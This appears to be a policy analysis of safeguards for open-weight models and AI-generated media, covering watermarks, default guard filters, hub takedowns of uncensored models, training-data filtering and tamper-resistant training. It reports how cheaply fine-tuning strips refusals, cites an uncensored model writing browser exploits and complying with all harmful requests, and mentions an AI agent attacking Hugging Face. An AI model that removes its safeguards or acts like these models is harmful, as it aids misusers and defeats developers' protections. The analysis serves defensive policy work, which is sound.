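The absence of a mark is harder to interpret. Before the reader checks for one, there is a 40% chance that an image is AI-made and a 4% chance that it is deceptive. If there is no mark, the image is probably a photograph, because the chance that it is AI-made falls to 11%, but the chance that it is deceptive rises to 5.6%. If the reader can tell that an unmarked image is AI-made from another clue, such as a hand with six fingers, the chance that it is deceptive is 51%.

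These figures depend on high uptake among honest makers. If only 38% of them kept the mark, an unmarked image would still have a 30% chance of being AI-made and a 4.4% chance of being deceptive, so a reader would learn very little from the missing mark.

Real detectors also raise false alarms. With the 5% error rate from the tests on Llama-2-7B, a detector would flag 30 of 600 human-written texts. That rate might be acceptable for estimating how much of the web is machine-written, but it would be far too high for accusing students of cheating. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can also forge marks. Someone could add an AI mark to a real photograph that embarrasses a politician, which would help the politician dismiss it as fake.

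A genuine watermark is weak evidence of who wrote a text or whether a picture is accurate. Anthropic states that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) treats a recovered mark as evidence of how a file was produced, and holds that the event in the picture still needs independent confirmation. For example, a newspaper might use AI to sharpen a photograph of a real flood, and the photograph would then carry a mark even though the flood happened.

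### The case for marks that deceivers don't keep

Most people who make AI images aren't trying to fool anyone, and the simplest benefit of a watermark is that it lets a platform label their pictures without asking them to do anything. A watermark also helps when someone else creates the confusion, as with the charity's flood picture. The person who reposts it may sincerely believe it's real, and would have no reason to look for a mark or remove it.

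Suppose careless people repost 20 of the 360 honest images as real. If the mark survives the repost, 18 of the 20 still have it, and a platform that labels half of all marked images labels 9 of them. The same platform labels only one of the 40 deceptive images. In the worth formula, the mark's coverage is high for harm from mistakes and very low for harm from deception. If a label prevents the same share of harm in both cases, most of the mark's value comes from careless reposts unless the average deceptive image does more than nine times as much harm as the average repost.

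Marks also help developers keep generated content out of training data. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research showing that models can get worse when trained on AI-generated material. A developer doesn't need to catch every item, and most people who post AI content online don't want to hide it from a training program. In the example above, discarding the marked images would remove 326 of the 400 AI images and none of the photographs.

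A company that watermarks its model's output can also benefit from the mark when filtering text, because it can recognise that output. Anthropic's key doesn't detect text from other companies' models, even if they use the same method. A developer who wants to filter out all marked text would therefore need access to each company's detector.

### The case against

The main danger is false reassurance. Many people would take a notice such as "no AI mark found" as a sign that an image was real, though the platform might mean only to report the result of a check. In the example, the notice would appear on 38 of the 40 deceptive images. Southern (2026) makes the same point about text in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. Failing to find Claude's mark in a passage doesn't show that a person wrote it, because the passage could be too short, or come from an older Claude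 model or another company's model.

Software that looks for other signs of AI generation is the obvious fallback. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of such detectors, calls them the only recourse for unmarked content. But the news report on Sora describes them as unreliable and says social media platforms haven't widely adopted them. If marks drew money and attention away from improving these detectors, readers could be more exposed to the images most likely to deceive them.

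Another objection is that marking text is unfair because it mostly burdens people who use the tools properly, as Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). The invented numbers are consistent with this, since honest people made 324 of the 326 marked images. How much that matters depends on what happens to someone whose work has a mark. A small label on a holiday card does no harm, but a student whose university bans AI could face an accusation over a translation of her own essay.

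The objection is stronger for text than for images. People routinely use a language model to polish or translate their ideas, and few readers would feel deceived by the result. A realistic picture of a flood that never happened can mislead people even if nobody meant it to, so a label does more good there, and it is usually less of a burden to the person who made the picture.

False reassurance is harder to avoid. A platform could remove the misleading notice by labelling only marked images. But the better the labelling works, the more readers will expect a label on anything AI-made, and the more easily they will believe an image without one.

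## Getting safeguards to the users who lack them

Stable Diffusion's watermark disappeared because every interface maker had to add it again. A safeguard is more likely to last if nobody downstream has to do anything to keep it. Toolmakers, hosting companies, model developers and lawmakers can all help arrange that, but they reach different users.

### Defaults in tools

The program a hobbyist uses to run his model could do much of the safety work he skips. It could download a small guard model with each chat model and use it to check replies unless he turned the checks off. It could add his system prompt to the developer's safety instructions instead of replacing them. A fine-tuning program could test a model's refusals before and after training, then warn him if they had weakened or if he had started from a base checkpoint that never had any.

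Changes like these would mainly help careless deployers, who don't object to a safeguard that doesn't inconvenience them. Research on savings suggests the effect could be large. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) found that when a US company began enrolling new employees in its pension savings plan unless they opted out, 86% took part, compared with about half of similar employees who had to sign up. But a savings plan benefits the person who joins it, whereas a guard model mostly protects people other than the hobbyist who runs it. It also slows his app and raises some false alarms, so he has more reason to opt out.

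The many Ollama machines left open to the internet show how a security default can fail. The scan that found them couldn't count the owners who left the restriction in place, so the default may have worked for most people. It failed where it blocked something owners wanted to do, such as use the model from a phone.

A toolmaker could avoid that problem by turning the filter on only when the owner opens the model to other people. Someone chatting alone with a model on a laptop gains little from a filter and would resent the delay. Once customers or strangers can use the model, the filter protects people who had no say in how the owner set up the model.

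The value of such a default depends on how many people keep it. In the invented example, 10% of careless deployers install the filter, which prevents 14.4 units of harm in that group. Suppose half of the group uses a program that starts shipping with the filter switched on, and the other half behaves as before. The filter then prevents 50.4 units if 60% of the program's users leave it on, but only 21.6 if 20% do. A toolmaker could measure how many users keep a safeguard by switching it on in half of new installations and counting how many still run it a month later.

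A few organisations could make such a change for many users. Longpre and colleagues attribute 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025 to one repackager, lmstudio-community. A repackager of that size could keep the conversation template intact in every chat model it ships and include a suitable guard with each one.

Defaults have less influence on people who want an uncensored model. The most widely used family of these models owes its position mainly to Ollama's library, but *Uncensored Open-weight Models* also describes a producer whose models are used in only 7% of the applications it found. Those applications have about 37% of the stars, so the developers of the more popular projects seem willing to look beyond the easiest choice.

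### Hosts and hubs

A company that runs models for customers can put a filter in front of all of them. The filter reaches careless deployers who rent a model and casual misusers, who may have neither the hardware nor the patience to run one themselves. It doesn't stop customers who go elsewhere, and some hosts try to attract them. The commercial host Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known producer and offers it alongside mainstream ones. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, other people have since published 73 repackaged copies of that model, so Venice.ai's decision also affected people who never used its service.

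A hub such as Hugging Face, which distributes files instead of running them, can let developers gate a download, so that users must accept conditions or share some information before getting the files. Longpre and colleagues found that gated models, including Meta's Llama series, made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. A gate lets the developer tell a careless deployer which checkpoint has had safety training, though many people probably click through without reading. Users can also avoid the gate once someone uploads an ungated copy.

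Developers can keep control of a model for longer by releasing it in stages. Casper and colleagues describe beta tests and other forms of limited access that let a developer watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards before publishing the weights. They also discuss keeping part of the model on the developer's server while the rest runs on the user's machine. This split slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part of a small model. During a staged release the safeguards reach every kind of user, but the developer loses control once the full weights are public.

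Hubs can also remove uncensored models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the magazine Transformer, reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July 2026. In early October the company took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose maker had marketed it for offensive hacking. The same maker's other uncensored models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3, and so did other people's models with similar marketing. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one and not the others.

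It is unclear whether the company's content policy bans models without refusals. The policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and a model without refusals may not have been designed for any of those. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it just turns a model into "an answering machine". Such models still pose a risk, as Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 show. The model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and in a separate set of tests it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

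Even a hub with a clear rule would struggle to remove a model completely. People repackage each uncensored original an average of 2.4 times, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. The copies sit under different accounts, in different file formats and on different sites, and no single company controls them all. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people, or roughly nine each. The second-busiest copying account and its models are no longer on Hugging Face, but copies made from its files are still in circulation. A hub also cannot delete files that people have already saved on their own machines.

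Suppose a hub finds and removes any given file 80% of the time. If a model exists as an original and two copies, there is a 49% chance that at least one file survives. With nine copies, the chance is 89%. This assumes the hub is equally likely to miss each file. A hub that traced copies back to their parent would do better, but Casper and colleagues note that hubs struggle to identify models that break their rules.

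Three repackaging accounts made about half of the copies, so acting against the busiest repackagers would affect more copies than acting against producers. But removing whole accounts could also remove many ordinary models. The third-busiest account has published more than 26,000 models, nearly all of them ordinary, so a hub would need to remove individual files instead.

Takedowns can still deter a casual misuser if they make an uncensored model harder to find or install, though a determined misuser would already have a copy or could make one. The growth in applications built on these models followed how easy the models were to install more closely than how many were available. Removing a model from a library that installs it with one command might therefore achieve more than deleting the original upload.

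### Leaving dangerous topics out of training

A model can't reveal a dangerous fact from memory if it never learned that fact. A developer can try to keep a model from learning such facts by removing text about the topic from the training data. Everyone who downloads the model then gets the safeguard, including people who start from the base checkpoint, which has no trained refusals. About two in five published fine-tunes of some popular models start from the base checkpoint.

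O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. The filter first searched the training data for documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and were kept. A small classifier could then select which of the rest to remove, but the strictest version removed them all. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

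The researchers measured the result safely by using biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities showed no clear loss. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training withstood.

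The result for ordinary fine-tuning may matter more to careless deployers. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on harmless encyclopaedia articles, the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics didn't increase. The same training quickly undid the rival safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its support tickets therefore can't accidentally bring back the dangerous knowledge, because neither the model nor the tickets ever contained it.

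Filtering also seems to work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exams, but their scores in other subjects didn't noticeably fall. They could still learn to refuse medical questions.

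Someone with the right data can cheaply undo the filtering of a model's training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines models that work with protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, especially the larger models. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time.

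Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. By contrast, the filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or roughly $11,500 at the $4 per processor-hour they assume. The main obstacle for an attacker is therefore getting suitable data and the skill to use it, rather than money, and they point out that some attackers will lack one or both. But anyone who succeeds can publish the retrained model for people who have neither.

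A filtered model can also use dangerous facts that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a supplied passage, and the filtered models did well when they had it. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, made them worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model would add little, because a person could run the same search. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search better than novices and the same may be true of models.

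Filtering works much better against some harms than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can limit a model's knowledge of a whole scientific field, but that it doesn't build durable protection against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering would not have helped with the teddy bear, since a model can't be useful around the house without knowing what matches are. It wouldn't stop the fraudster either, because a phishing message takes only ordinary writing skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering large datasets can be expensive and error-prone, and can reduce data quality.

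### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also train a finished model so that its refusals are harder to remove. Researchers who propose these defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences of these kinds last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Attacks this short may take minutes and cost very little.

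*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest tests of tampering so far. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences, and tried 40 settings for each combination. It scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, ignoring any attack that badly damaged the model's general ability. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. One defence lowered this score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18% on a general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original.

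These results are discouraging for stopping misusers, but less so for protecting careless deployers. After harmless fine-tuning, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a score of 0.35, while a version with one of the defences averaged 0.26. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. This is closer to what might happen if a company fine-tuned a model on support tickets that included a few nasty exchanges. After they tuned the defences for this case, one defence cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it was much less effective on a Llama base model, whose score fell only to 0.41.

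A defence that fails against every serious attacker could therefore still be worth having. Suppose the bank and a hundred other companies fine-tune the same model on ordinary data. If the defence keeps most of the refusals intact in the fine-tuned models, it prevents harm even though a misuser could remove it in an afternoon. Researchers usually judge these defences against deliberate attacks, so they may reject some that would help careless deployers. The evidence comes from only a few small models, and a developer would need to check that the defence doesn't make the model worse at its intended task.

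### Licences and model cards

Documents are the cheapest way to reach deployers, but only some deployers read them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found that 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had some safety information, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model. The amount of safety information in a card was almost unrelated to the model's popularity and more closely related to who developed it.

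Many of the safety sections are too vague to act on. If the bank reads only that a model "may generate harmful content," it can't tell when this happens or how the developer tested for it. Chae and colleagues propose a standard card that would list a model's ancestors, describe its safety training and report test results. The card would help a careful deployer choose a checkpoint and save some of the work of a before-and-after test. The hobbyist who copies the sample code would get little from the card unless the hub showed its most important line next to the download button.

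Use policies are difficult to enforce. People may never have agreed to a policy that appears only as a link, and US courts have generally been sceptical of such terms. The licence may also contradict the policy. About 61% of the models in the study use permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant broad rights and leave little room for restrictions on use. Even if the policy is valid, the developer can't see what people do with a model on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues found that models whose licences include a use policy made up 9.7% of downloads in 2025, down from 14.5% in 2023. A bank's lawyers will take such a policy seriously, but it is unlikely to deter a fraudster who is already breaking the law.

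### Marking laws and duties on modifiers

Laws can place duties on the companies whose AI systems others build on. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio those generators produce. If they license a system to another company, the contract must require the licensee to keep the disclosure working. If the licensor learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

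This addresses the problem with Sora, whose marks didn't reach the products that other companies built on it. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, it also bars sites that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly offering a generator that doesn't add the required disclosures. Under that timetable, the duties on licensees are in force in December 2026, but the duty on hosting platforms is not.

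The rule for hosting platforms could change more than the one for licensees, because a hub supplies thousands of deployers who have never signed a contract with the developer. But how it applies to open weights is unclear. Stable Diffusion's watermark was never in the weights. If the rule pushes developers to train marks into the weights, the marks will remain when someone runs the model with different software, though fine-tuning can still weaken them. The word "knowingly" also gives some protection to a hub that hasn't checked the models it hosts.

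Article 50 of the EU AI Act is broader. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, and it requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. There are exceptions, such as for tools that only help with standard editing. Systems released under open-source licences must also comply. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for generators already on the market by the start date, so their deadline depends on the final wording of that change. The EU's code on marking is a voluntary way to show compliance, and it probably appeals most to companies that already intend to comply.

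EU law can also treat people who modify general-purpose models as providers, but few of them change a model enough to qualify. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Their duties then cover only the modification. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and removing refusals can take far less. The threshold spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but it also excludes nearly everyone who makes uncensored models. Other laws may still apply to their actions or the products they build.

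### Which option changes the outcome

The table shows where each option is likely to make a difference if the others stay as they are. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above, because hardly any of these options has been tested directly for its effect on harm.

| Option | Careful deployers | Careless deployers | Casual misusers | Determined misusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard on by default in local tools | Slightly; many would install one anyway | Yes, if they keep it | Only if switching it off is a nuisance | No |
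| Filter run by the host | Somewhat | Yes | Yes, unless another host is as easy to use | No |
| Gated download | Slightly | Slightly, if it points them to the tuned checkpoint | Slightly | No |
| Removal of uncensored models | No | Hardly | Somewhat, if the easiest copies go too | No |
| Filtered training data | Slightly | Yes, for the filtered topics | Yes, until someone shares a retrained copy | Delays those without data or skill |
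| Tamper-resistant training | Somewhat, when they fine-tune | Probably, when they fine-tune | Hardly; others make the copies they use | No |
| Model cards and use policies | Yes | Slightly | No | No |
| Marking laws | Yes | Yes, where the duty falls on their supplier | Slightly | No |

Most of the options help careless deployers, especially those that require nothing from them. A developer worried about products like the teddy bear should therefore start with hosts and toolmakers. A filter would help such a product far more than removing virology papers from the training data.

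Filtered training data is the only option not marked "No" for determined misusers, and even that mostly just delays them. If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, the developer's most important choice is whether to release the weights at all, because none of the other options can make up for getting that choice wrong.

### Costs, research and the power of hosts

Small developers could reasonably object that all this adds to their costs, which poor compatibility between safety tools already raises. The best reply is to have the people who make the models and tools do more of the work. A hobbyist who builds on a filtered model pays nothing for the filtering and doesn't have to write code for a guard that his tool already runs.

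That shifts the burden upstream, where some of the operators are small too. One of the five busiest repackagers of uncensored models is a conversion service run by three people. A law that required every repackager to test every file could drive out such services while large companies carried on. It would be fairer to leave the testing to the developer or the hub and ask repackagers only to keep the developer's template and pass on the developer's safety information, which takes almost no work.

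Researchers also worry that safeguards can hinder their work. A model that knows no virology is less useful for vaccine research, and people who study how refusals work may need models that don't refuse. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, the company's staff used an open-weight model because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked their analysis. François and colleagues argue that openness can improve safety, because outsiders can examine a model and build their own protections.

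Developers can meet part of this objection by giving trusted researchers access to knowledge withheld from the public. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database and connect its hosted model to it only for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that confines such knowledge to a small part of the model, so the developer can remove that part before public release and keep the complete version for approved users. Both approaches still require researchers to ask permission, which may exclude students, independent researchers and people in countries the company doesn't serve. That loss is easier to justify for pandemic viruses than for ordinary hacking or explicit fiction.

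The third objection is that these measures give hosts and hubs too much power. If most people get their models through a few sites, those sites can decide what is available, and their commercial interests may affect the decision. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes this a practical concern. Even if the October takedown was right, doing it without explanation was a bad use of that power.

Some measures give a host more control than others. Customers keep the final decision when they can switch off a filter, or when a guard comes with a local program. Removing a model takes that decision away, so a hub should have a narrower rule for removal, give its reasons and let the maker appeal. Copies will survive on other sites, which limits the harm of removing the wrong model as much as the benefit of removing the right one.
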